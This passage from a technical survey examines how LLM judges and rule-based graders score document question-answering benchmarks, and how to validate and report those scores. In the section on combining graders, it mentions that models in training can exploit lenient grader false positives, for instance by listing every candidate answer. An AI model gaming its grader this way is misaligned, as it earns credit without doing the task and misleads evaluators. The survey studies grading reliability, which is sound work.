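A correlation of 0.85 doesn't mean 85% agreement. For two sets of yes-or-no verdicts, this correlation equals the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Feng and colleagues report for their judges. Those values were between 0.92 and 0.95. The DocScope judges therefore did somewhat better, perhaps because they are newer models or because the answers were easier to compare.

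The string scores were at a disadvantage in this test because they had no extractor to shorten the answers. For example, "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" failed to match "2". An extraction pipeline should handle that case easily. Lowering the F1 cut-off to 0.3 raised F1's correlation with human grades only to 0.45, so a better threshold wouldn't have made up for the missing extractor.

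The sample also seems to exclude many answers that exact match would have graded correctly. Ho and colleagues couldn't calculate a correlation for exact match on Llama 3.1 70B, because none of its answers in the sample matched a reference exactly. Yet in their larger samples of about 1,000 questions per dataset, the same model's answers matched exactly 34% of the time on one dataset and 61% on another. A random sample of 161 questions would almost certainly have included some exact matches, so these questions appear to be ones where at least this model's answer was worded differently from the reference. The judges do have an advantage on such answers, but the 0.22 probably understates how well exact match works on all answers.

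The researchers also removed 39 of the 200 questions they first sampled because the reference answer was wrong. This is sensible for testing a grader, but the correlations therefore describe grading with correct reference answers. On a benchmark whose reference answers haven't been checked, both approaches would agree less well with someone who checked the passage.

Ho and colleagues tried several versions of the judge's prompt, starting with one that included the passage and six worked examples. Leaving out the passage raised Qwen 2.5 72B's correlation from 0.85 to 0.91, and leaving out the examples raised it to 0.88. This supports the decision in DocScope and MMLongBench-Doc-V2 to withhold the document. Ho and colleagues conclude that prompt wording has little effect, which is fair for Qwen but less so for Mistral 7B, whose correlation ranged from 0.65 to 0.80 across the versions.

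They also looked for judges that favour their own answers. For each of four models, they counted the answers the model accepted when judging itself but six other judges all rejected. Among answers without an exact match, these made up 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 1% for the other three models. Some of the 5.8% may be ordinary mistakes by a small judge. The low figures for the larger models suggest that favouritism is a minor problem when the judge has a clear reference answer. This makes DocScope's use of a Qwen judge on Qwen models less worrying.

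Unlike Feng and colleagues, they break down the best judge's agreement by type of answer:

| Answer type | Number of answers | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 | 1.00 |
| Number | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 464 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 160 | 0.86 |
| Place | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job | 72 | 0.35 |

Each question has eight answers, so the date result comes from only two questions and the job result from nine, and neither is precise. The job score is low because many of these answers are short lists. One reference is "actor", and the answer adds screenwriter, director, producer and singer. Another reference names a wrestler, actor and hip hop musician, and the answer gives only "hip hop artist". People marked both answers wrong, but the judge accepted them. The judge's instructions were only to check whether the answer matched the reference or was a valid alternative, whereas DocScope's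 judge has an explicit rule against missing and extra items. The 0.973 on DocScope isn't broken down by answer type, so it doesn't show how well that rule works.

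## Combining rules with a judge

Several research teams combine rules, which seldom accept a wrong number, with LLM judges, which seldom reject a correct paraphrase. The combined grader doesn't necessarily keep both strengths, because its errors depend on the order of the steps and on which step decides the grade.

### Judging an extracted answer

The simplest combination keeps the extractor and replaces only the matching rules with an LLM judge. *Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare systems that answer questions about large document collections. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, receive the question, the reference answer and the extracted final answer, but not the rest of the response or the name of the system.

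A judge that grades the extracted answer can accept a paraphrase that edit distance would reject, but it can't restore anything the extractor lost. A correct response gets credit only if both steps succeed. If the extractor spoils 4% of correct responses and the judge rejects 3% of the rest, the grader rejects $1 - 0.96 \times 0.97$, or 6.9%, of correct responses. The judge will also accept a wrong response if the extractor replaces its answer with the right one, such as by returning 2.3 for a response that concluded 3.1%.

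Hasson and colleagues also report exact match, which can give very different results from the judge. On 193 questions about 350 hotel descriptions, one version of their system and a rival called SRAG both score 14.5% on exact match, but the GPT-4.1 judge gives them 62.4% and 46.6%, respectively.

The two judges usually give similar averages, within six points of each other for both versions of ScalableRAG on every dataset. But GPT-4.1 gives another system, GraphRAG, 35.5% on a set of congressional hearing transcripts, while Gemini gives it 14.0%. The judges can award fractional credit, so they may have scored partial answers differently. Extracting a short answer first doesn't guarantee that two judges will agree on it.

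### Extracting and grading in one call

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, put answer extraction and matching into one prompt. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, about 85% of them multiple-choice, and needed a grader that would work on all of them. Their judge, GPT-5.4, reads the question, the reference answer and the full response without its reasoning text. The prompt's format hint and comparison rule change with the task. The hint describes what the extracted answer should look like, such as a single letter or a sorted set of identifiers, and the rule defines a match. The judge writes the extracted answer, then a verdict, then a one-sentence reason.

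Because the judge has the whole response when it decides, it can still grade correctly when the extraction is poor. The written extraction also lets a person see whether a wrong verdict came from misreading the response or from comparing it incorrectly with the reference answer.

However, the judge has the reference while it extracts the answer, so it could pick whichever candidate matches. To guard against this, the prompt instructs it to copy the stated answer without correcting or inferring. In one response, Llama 3.3 named the correct type of software weakness, CWE-79, but then considered several others without settling on one, and the judge recorded that there was no answer. The same strictness would probably count against the field sports response, which has no "4" to copy.

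Berriche and colleagues tested this grader in three ways:

- People checked 80 randomly chosen decisions and agreed with all of them. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 95%.
- They then checked 120 harder cases. In half of them the judge had found no final answer, and in the other half its verdict conflicted with that of a pattern extractor. The judge was right on 113 (94.2%).
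- Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded 437,508 stored responses from nine models and agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts. No model's score changed by more than 0.22 points.

These are strong results, but only 16 of the 80 random cases were open-ended, so they provide little evidence about document answers. The checks also exposed a weakness of format hints. On one true-or-false task, the hint used different labels from the reference answers, so the researchers had to correct the verdicts before calculating scores.

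### Calling a judge only when parsing fails

In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of judge calls by trying a regular expression first. They tell models to put the final answer in a box or after "Answer:", and the regular expression searches for either format. If it finds neither, a small judge, GPT-5.1 mini, receives the problem, the reference answer and the last 20 tokens of the output, and checks whether those tokens contain the reference answer in some form.

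Calling a judge only when parsing fails recovers correct answers that lack a marker, but it leaves wrongly extracted answers uncorrected. When a pattern picks up the wrong number, the code treats parsing as successful, compares that number with the reference, records a 0 and never calls the judge. In the Korean examination test by Park and colleagues, all 483 disagreements between patterns and judge involved responses where a pattern had matched, so a fallback judge would have graded none of them.

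Loose patterns make the problem worse because they almost always match something. Berriche and colleagues print the code of an extractor for multiple-choice answers. It first looks for "Answer:" and a letter, then for a letter alone on a line. If both searches fail, it accepts the first letter of a line that starts with A, B, C or D. As printed, the code would read a closing sentence that begins "Based on" as option B.

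A pattern extractor and the judge gave conflicting verdicts on 50,456 of the audit's 414,520 multiple-choice responses (12%). The human check included 60 of these responses. Even if all seven of the judge's errors were among them, the extractor was wrong on at least 53.

Prucs and colleagues sensibly limit this risk by using only two strict patterns. The 20-token window is harder to justify for documents. It holds about 15 English words, which may be enough for the end of a mathematics solution. But GPT-4o's response about interest coverage continues after the ratio, so the number could fall outside the window, and the 107-character reference answer about registering at the campus hospital probably wouldn't fit. The judge also checks whether the reference answer is present, which is a weaker test than checking whether the response gives it as the final answer. Prucs and colleagues don't report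 the grader's error rate or how often the judge ran.

### Accepting either verdict or requiring both

*Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models on long inputs, uses two graders for two sets of document questions and keeps the higher score for each response. A response counts as correct if DeepSeek-V3.2 judges it correct or if it contains the reference answer as a string.

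When scores are yes-or-no, taking the higher of the two graders' scores accepts a response if either grader accepts it. This reduces false negatives, because a correct response fails only if both graders reject it, but it increases false positives, because a wrong response passes if either grader accepts it. Requiring both graders to accept has the opposite effect.

The table illustrates this with 100 invented responses, 60 of them correct. The rules reject 12 of the correct responses and the judge rejects 3, with 2 rejected by both. Of the 40 wrong responses, the rules accept 2 and the judge accepts 4, with 1 accepted by both. The rules find no answer in 13 responses. Among these, the judge accepts 7 of the 8 correct responses and 1 of the 5 wrong ones.

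| Grader | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted | Total errors | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 12 | 2 | 14 | 50% |
| Judge alone | 3 | 4 | 7 | 61% |
| Accept if either accepts | 2 | 5 | 7 | 63% |
| Accept only if both accept | 13 | 1 | 14 | 48% |
| Rules first, judge if nothing parses | 5 | 3 | 8 | 58% |

Here, accepting a response if either the rules or the judge accepts it is no more accurate than using the judge alone, because the rules add one correct response and one wrong one. In general, adding rules this way reduces errors only if most of the responses that the rules accept and the judge rejects are correct. That is likely when the rule is exact equality, since it almost never accepts a wrong answer.

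Substring matching is much less safe. A reference of "4" matches "page 14" unless the code checks for word boundaries, and "approved" matches "not approved" even with that check. Llama 3.3's undecided response would also pass because it mentions CWE-79.

Xu and colleagues recognized a similar problem during training. They usually rewarded a model for the share of the reference's words that appeared in its answer. On questions that compare several entities, a model could earn this reward by listing every candidate, so they used a judge for those questions instead. Substring matching rewards the same kind of list. Their evaluation keeps the higher of the substring and judge scores, so such a list gets credit even if the judge marks it wrong. They report no human check of the combined score.

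If a benchmark accepts a response when either the rules or the judge accepts it, it can run the rules first and send only the rejected responses to the judge without changing any verdicts. In the example, this reduces the judge calls from 100 to 50. Calling the judge only after a parsing failure takes 13 calls.

### A rule for each question

*XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark with 1,519 questions about professional documents, puts much of the judgment into the reference data by giving each question its own verification rule. The rule specifies the unit, rounding and tolerance for a decimal number, and includes accepted aliases for text. Language models proposed the questions, answers and rules, and 194 human experts checked them against the documents. Code calculates accuracy without an LLM judge, although a language model first extracts the final answers of agent systems.

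Rules written for individual questions can handle cases that no general rule can. An annotator could accept answers within 0.01 of the interest coverage ratio of 17.85 and, on another question, any answer that rounds to 2.3. For a chart value of 45.2, the annotator could require an exact match, so that 45.6 fails. The same rules then apply to every system, and anyone can inspect them.

The method is weaker for text answers because annotators can't predict every correct wording, and 945 of the 1,519 questions (62%) have text answers. The simplified scoring code printed in the paper is also looser than the rules the paper describes. Those rules require integers to match exactly, but the code accepts numbers within 5%, so it would accept 42 when the reference is 40. For text, the code accepts any answer that contains the reference or has an edit similarity to it of at least 0.8. It would therefore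 accept "not approved" when the reference is "approved", and "18-24 year olds" when the reference is "18-29 year olds". The full code may apply the stricter rules.

Such rules can change which model scores higher. Of two Qwen3.5 models that read the documents as page images, the 35-billion-parameter one has higher accuracy than the 9-billion one (24.2% against 19.8%) but much lower ANLS (11.6% against 20.1%). This is probably because the larger model wrote longer answers, which can contain the reference and still have low edit similarity. The paper doesn't report how often its accuracy rules agree with human graders, so it's unclear which measure better reflects how many answers are correct.

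### How much the pipeline changes scores

The cybersecurity audit shows how much grading choices can change a score for the same responses. One of its benchmarks, RedSage-Bench, has several scores, none of them designated as the main one. Primus-Merged, a model specialized for cybersecurity, scores 0.3% when its response must match the reference letter exactly and 80.0% when the response only has to begin with it, because the model usually gives the letter and then keeps writing. With the same change, RedSage-Qwen3 rises from 10.8% to 86.0% and moves from seventh place to a tie for fourth. For five of the ten models, the score changes by less than a point.

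Scores also depend on how a benchmark counts responses that its rules can't parse. On one task, the extractor found an answer in only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. The benchmark excludes unparsed responses and so reports 100%, whereas counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. A fallback judge might not have helped much, because the example responses in the paper contain no answer. When Berriche and colleagues reran the model with standardized settings and their own judge, it scored 70.9%.

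Even a grader that reads every response perfectly needs a comparison rule, set before grading starts, that decides when to give partial credit. On 50 questions about which group carried out a cyberattack, Llama 3.3 scores 44% if it must name the right group and 70% if a related group also counts.

Berriche and colleagues also standardized all eight benchmarks. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one of them. The correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from -0.47 to 0.73, where 1 means the order did not change. Grading explains only part of these shifts, because the new runs also changed prompts, token limits and other settings. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge had a far smaller effect. The two judges' rankings of nine models had a correlation of 0.98. At least for multiple-choice questions, the choice between two strong judges seems to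 matter much less than the rest of the pipeline.

### Choosing by answer format and purpose

No single design suits every answer in a document benchmark. The evidence on rules and judges supports a different combination for each format:

| Answer | Suggested grader |
|---|---|
| Integer with a required marker | Exact equality on the marked text, and a judge if the marker is missing |
| Financial figure with units | Code that compares value, sign, unit and scale within a tolerance set for the question, and a judge if any of these is unclear |
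| Name | Acceptance if the whole answer equals a listed alias, and a judge otherwise |
| Complete list | A judge to match individual items, and code to check that none is missing or extra |
| Free explanation | A judge that reads the full response and checks it against a list of required points |

When a response gives an integer after the answer marker, an LLM judge would rarely change the result, so the judge can be reserved for responses without a marker. It should then read the whole response instead of the last few words. If extra text follows the marker, the grader should treat it as a parsing failure unless the number is unambiguous.

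If a response gives a financial figure without its unit or scale, the code should pass the full response to a judge, along with the question's tolerance and required unit, instead of filling in the missing information. This applies, for example, when the response gives "1.6" and the reference is $1.6 million.

For names, the shortcut should apply only when the entire answer matches. Accepting any response that contains the name would also accept lists of guesses and negated answers. The judge can handle abbreviations and spelling variants missing from the alias list.

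For lists, the division of work between the judge and the code is similar to that in *ListQA*, but the code checks whether the list is complete instead of calculating F1. Code can do little to grade free explanations, but annotators can make the judge's task more definite by writing down the points that a correct explanation must include.

The best way to combine the graders also depends on what the grade is for. A leaderboard needs few false positives and few false negatives, so a weak rule shouldn't be able to overrule the judge. During training, a model can learn to exploit false positives, so it is safer to reward a response only when both graders accept it, even if some correct responses earn no reward. A developer looking for a system's mistakes can run both graders and read the responses they disagree on.

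## Validating the grader and reporting the score

A grader's error rates depend on the answers and systems it grades, so figures from DocScope or a mathematics benchmark can't replace a check on the benchmark being used. To run that check, researchers have people label a sample of responses as right or wrong, then compare the labels with the grader's verdicts.

### Choosing the responses

The sample should cover every system in the comparison and every answer format, with unanswerable questions as a separate group. Responses should be chosen at random within each group. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends 30 or more human labels per system and sets 15 as the minimum. Any responses used to improve the judge's prompt should be kept out of this sample.

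It also helps to sample by verdict, because false negatives occur only among rejected responses and a random sample may contain few of those. Researchers can label equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose a grader accepts 700 of a system's 1,000 responses and rejects 300. People label 100 from each group and find 2 wrong responses among the accepted ones and 20 right responses among the rejected ones. Without weighting, the grader appears to have rejected 20 of 118 right responses, or 17%. Each labelled acceptance represents seven responses, however, and each labelled rejection represents three. With these weights, the grader rejected 60 of 746 right responses (8%) and accepted 14 of 254 wrong ones (5.5%).

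### Labelling without the verdict

At least two people should label each response independently, using the question, the reference answer, the full response and the grader's own rules. They shouldn't see the grader's verdict or the name of the system. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a design that needed less labelling. One expert labelled a stratified random sample of 320 responses, and another labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The 100 shared responses show how well the two experts agree, but the other 220 labels depend on one person.

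Researchers should calculate agreement between human reviewers before resolving their disagreements, because it gives a standard to compare the grader against. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed more closely with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.82) than either did with the LLM judge (0.69 and 0.64). The judge therefore had room to improve, and most of its errors were false positives.

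The labellers can then discuss their disagreements and send any they can't resolve to a third person. Some disagreements will expose a gap in the rules, such as whether a list of four sports counts as answering "4". If a labeller suspects that the reference is wrong, it is best to flag it and still label the response against it. This keeps the grader's errors separate from the annotators'.

The main results are the false-negative and false-positive rates for each format and each system. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting both rates with intervals that treat all responses to one question as a group. An awkward reference answer can cause the same grading error for ten systems, and those ten errors are much weaker evidence than errors on ten different questions.

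### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of responses on which two graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations, a language model and a person made the same decision about 48 of 53 papers, so $P_o$ is 0.906. $P_e$ is 0.570, which gives a kappa of 0.78.

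Raw agreement can mislead when one label dominates. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed automatic annotations of AI agents' work. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they marked almost everything as correct. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 92% agreement. The study's preferred measure is an adjusted kappa, $2P_o - 1$, which only rescales raw agreement and so can't show whether the experts recognized the rare errors.

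Kappa has its own weakness, because it changes with the share of correct responses even when the grader's error rates stay the same. For example, a grader that accepts 95% of correct responses and rejects 95% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.90 if half the responses are correct, but 0.63 if 95% of them are.

For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which equals AUROC for a yes-or-no judge. They compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which break a safety rule. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second agrees with the human labels more often (90% against 85%), but it would shrink a true difference between two systems to 49% of its size, while the first would shrink it to 61%. Kappa is still useful for comparing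 a grader with people on the same responses.

### From 150 to 600 labels

The table shows 95% Wilson intervals for a grader that agrees with people on 96% of responses and rejects 4% of the correct ones, assuming half the sampled responses are correct. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for small samples and found that most bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were too narrow.

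| Labelled responses | Interval for agreement | Interval for false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 91.5% to 98.2% | 1.4% to 11.1% |
| 300 | 93.1% to 97.7% | 1.8% to 8.5% |
| 600 | 94.1% to 97.3% | 2.3% to 6.9% |

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the width of the agreement interval, from 6.6 points to 3.2. A sample of 150, the size DocScope used, can show that a grader is broadly reliable, but it is too small to distinguish a false-negative rate of 2% from one of 10%.

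Estimating rates for individual formats takes more labels. If 600 responses are spread evenly over the four formats and the unanswerable questions, each group has about 60 right responses. A grader that rejects two of the 60 has a false-negative rate of 3.3%, but the confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 11.4%. Few benchmarks could collect enough labels for every combination of format and system, so it is more practical to report a rate for each format across all systems and a rate for each system across all formats.

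### How grading errors reverse a ranking

If the grader accepts a share $h$ of right responses (its hit rate) and a share $p$ of wrong ones, a system with true accuracy $a$ has an observed accuracy of

$$s = ah + (1-a)p.$$

Suppose system A is truly at 70% and system B at 66%, and the grader accepts 2% of wrong responses from both. System A writes long answers, and the grader accepts only 80% of its right ones. System B writes short answers, and the grader accepts 95% of its right ones. The observed scores are

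$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.02 = 56.6\%$$

for A and

$$0.66 \times 0.95 + 0.34 \times 0.02 = 63.4\%$$

for B. System A is four points better but appears almost seven points worse. More questions wouldn't help, because the error comes from the grader.

If the error rates are known, solving the equation for $a$ recovers the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{s-p}{h-p}$$

For system A, this is $(0.566 - 0.02)/(0.80 - 0.02) = 0.70$. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a judge that decides whether two peer reviews make the same criticism. The judge correctly labels 87.1% of true matches and 96.8% of other pairs. At those rates, a raw match rate of 5% falls to about 2% after correction, because most of the apparent matches are mistakes. The paper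 reports both raw and corrected figures, so readers can see how much the correction changes the result.

### Uncertainty in the corrected score

In practice, $h$ and $p$ are estimates from the labelled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for this. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{h-p}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N} + (1-a)^2\frac{p(1-p)}{m_0} + a^2\frac{h(1-h)}{m_1}},$$

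where $N$ is the number of graded responses, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong responses in the labelled sample. Suppose system A answers 1,082 questions and people label 150 of its responses, 105 of them right. The corrected score is then 70%, plus or minus about 8 points. Ignoring the grader and reporting the share of the 150 that people marked right would give plus or minus 7.3 points. Here the correction removes the bias but is less precise than the human labels alone.

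Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts with the human result and adjusts it if the grader's verdicts suggest that the sample was unusually easy or hard:

$$\hat{a} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(s_{\text{rest}} - s_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of the sample that people marked right, and the two $s$ terms are the shares of the remaining responses and of the sample that the grader accepts. The weight $\lambda$ is estimated from the data and is close to 0 if the grader is uninformative. For system A, this method narrows the interval to plus or minus 5.4 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

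Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it stays unbiased when the labelled sample and the benchmark contain different shares of right responses, as long as $h$ and $p$ are the same in both. PPI can be biased when the shares differ. Labelling a random sample of the system's own benchmark responses avoids this problem, so PPI is the better choice for the validation described here.

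### When corrections fail

Measuring the grader's error rates on one system and reusing them for the others, to save labelling, can't repair a reversed ranking, because applying one formula to both scores keeps their order. When system A's score is corrected with system B's hit rate, it becomes 58.7%, and A appears 7.3 points behind B, a larger gap than before the correction.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Judges read each model's reasoning, without its final answer or the answer key, and decided whether it led to the right option. Fiedler then compared several estimates with the true scores. On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

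| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Reusing Qwen's error rates made a wrong result much worse, and the interval did not reflect the error. PPI got the direction right but overstated the lead.

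Fiedler recommends checking $h-p$ for each system, and the difference between systems, before trusting a correction. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by $h-p$, so a small value magnifies any error in the rates. In the biology test, $h-p$ was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A correction can still mislead after passing the check. On mathematics questions, the difference between the two models' values was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was truly 0.3 points ahead.

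Judging is much easier with a short reference answer. For the DocScope judges, $h-p$ is above 0.9, so dividing by it magnifies errors very little. But a difference in hit rates between systems would still directly bias the comparison, as it does for systems A and B.

A judge's error rates can also change when developers update the system it grades. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions, using judges that saw each proposed code change but not the test results. Raw verdicts misstated the difference between versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted more wrong changes from stronger agents than from weaker ones on the same tasks. Li therefore recommends labelling current outputs from both versions.

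The correction matters even when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, when a judge with a kappa of 0.81 graded equally good systems, a standard significance test showed a difference between them about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### What a published score should state

Berriche and colleagues audited cybersecurity benchmarks and couldn't reproduce 44 of 72 pipeline settings from the documentation alone. Some of the missing settings had a large effect on scores. One benchmark limited output to five tokens, below the provider's minimum of 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The scoring code found matching letters in the error messages and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. On another benchmark, the paper and the released code specified different sampling settings, and the difference changed one model's score by 40 points.

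A score for document question answering should come with the following information:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Response text | Whether the grader read the full response, a tagged answer or an extracted answer, and whether this included reasoning text |
| Tested model | Exact version, prompt, sampling settings and token limit, with the number of responses that reached the limit |
| Extractor | The patterns in order, or the model version, settings and prompt |
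| Comparison | The matching code or full judge prompt, including tolerances and the rule for lists |
| Judge | Exact version, provider, reasoning and sampling settings, and date of the run |
| Dataset | Version, number of questions and any exclusions |
| Failures | Counts of failed calls, empty responses, and unreadable answers or verdicts, and how each affects the score |
| Validation | Sampling method, number of labels, human agreement, and both error rates by format and system, with intervals |
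| Correction | The raw score, any corrected score, the method and its interval |

Releasing the code and the individual verdicts is the surest way to provide most of this information. The failure counts should be reported prominently because the way failures are scored can change the results. On one vulnerability-scoring task in the audit, giving unreadable answers the maximum penalty instead of excluding them lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points.

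### Why V1 and V2 scores need separate tables

If a leaderboard lists one system at 62% on MMLongBench-Doc and another at 68% on MMLongBench-Doc-V2, the six-point difference could reflect better reading, the new judge, the corrected references or the different set of questions. Removing 11 questions would raise a score from 60.0% to 60.6% if the system had failed all of them.

Zhang doesn't report V1 and V2 scores for the same systems. Even with those scores, subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't make V1 and V2 results comparable, because the gap between them depends on how each system words its answers. V2 scores from different judge models have the same problem on a smaller scale.

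The solution is to regrade every system's saved responses with the same grader. Changing the grader and the references one at a time shows what caused each change in score. For MMLongBench-Doc, a researcher could run the old grader with the old references, then the old grader with the corrected references, and finally the new judge with the corrected references. This works for the 1,033 V2 questions whose wording hasn't changed. The other 38 need new responses because the saved ones answer different questions.

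Regrading is possible only if the developers saved the full responses. Systems with only a published score should stay in a separate table until someone runs them again.

The human labels remain useful when the grader changes, because they record whether each response is correct. The researchers can run the new judge on the labelled responses and calculate its error rates without more human labelling. They need new labels only where the reference or the marking rules have changed, or if they used the old labels to tune the new judge. They should read a sample of the responses whose verdict changed, since a higher score could come from fewer false negatives or more false positives.

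As Li points out, regrading a fixed set of labelled responses detects changes in the judge but not grading errors that only a new system's outputs cause. Each system that joins the leaderboard therefore needs its own labelled sample.
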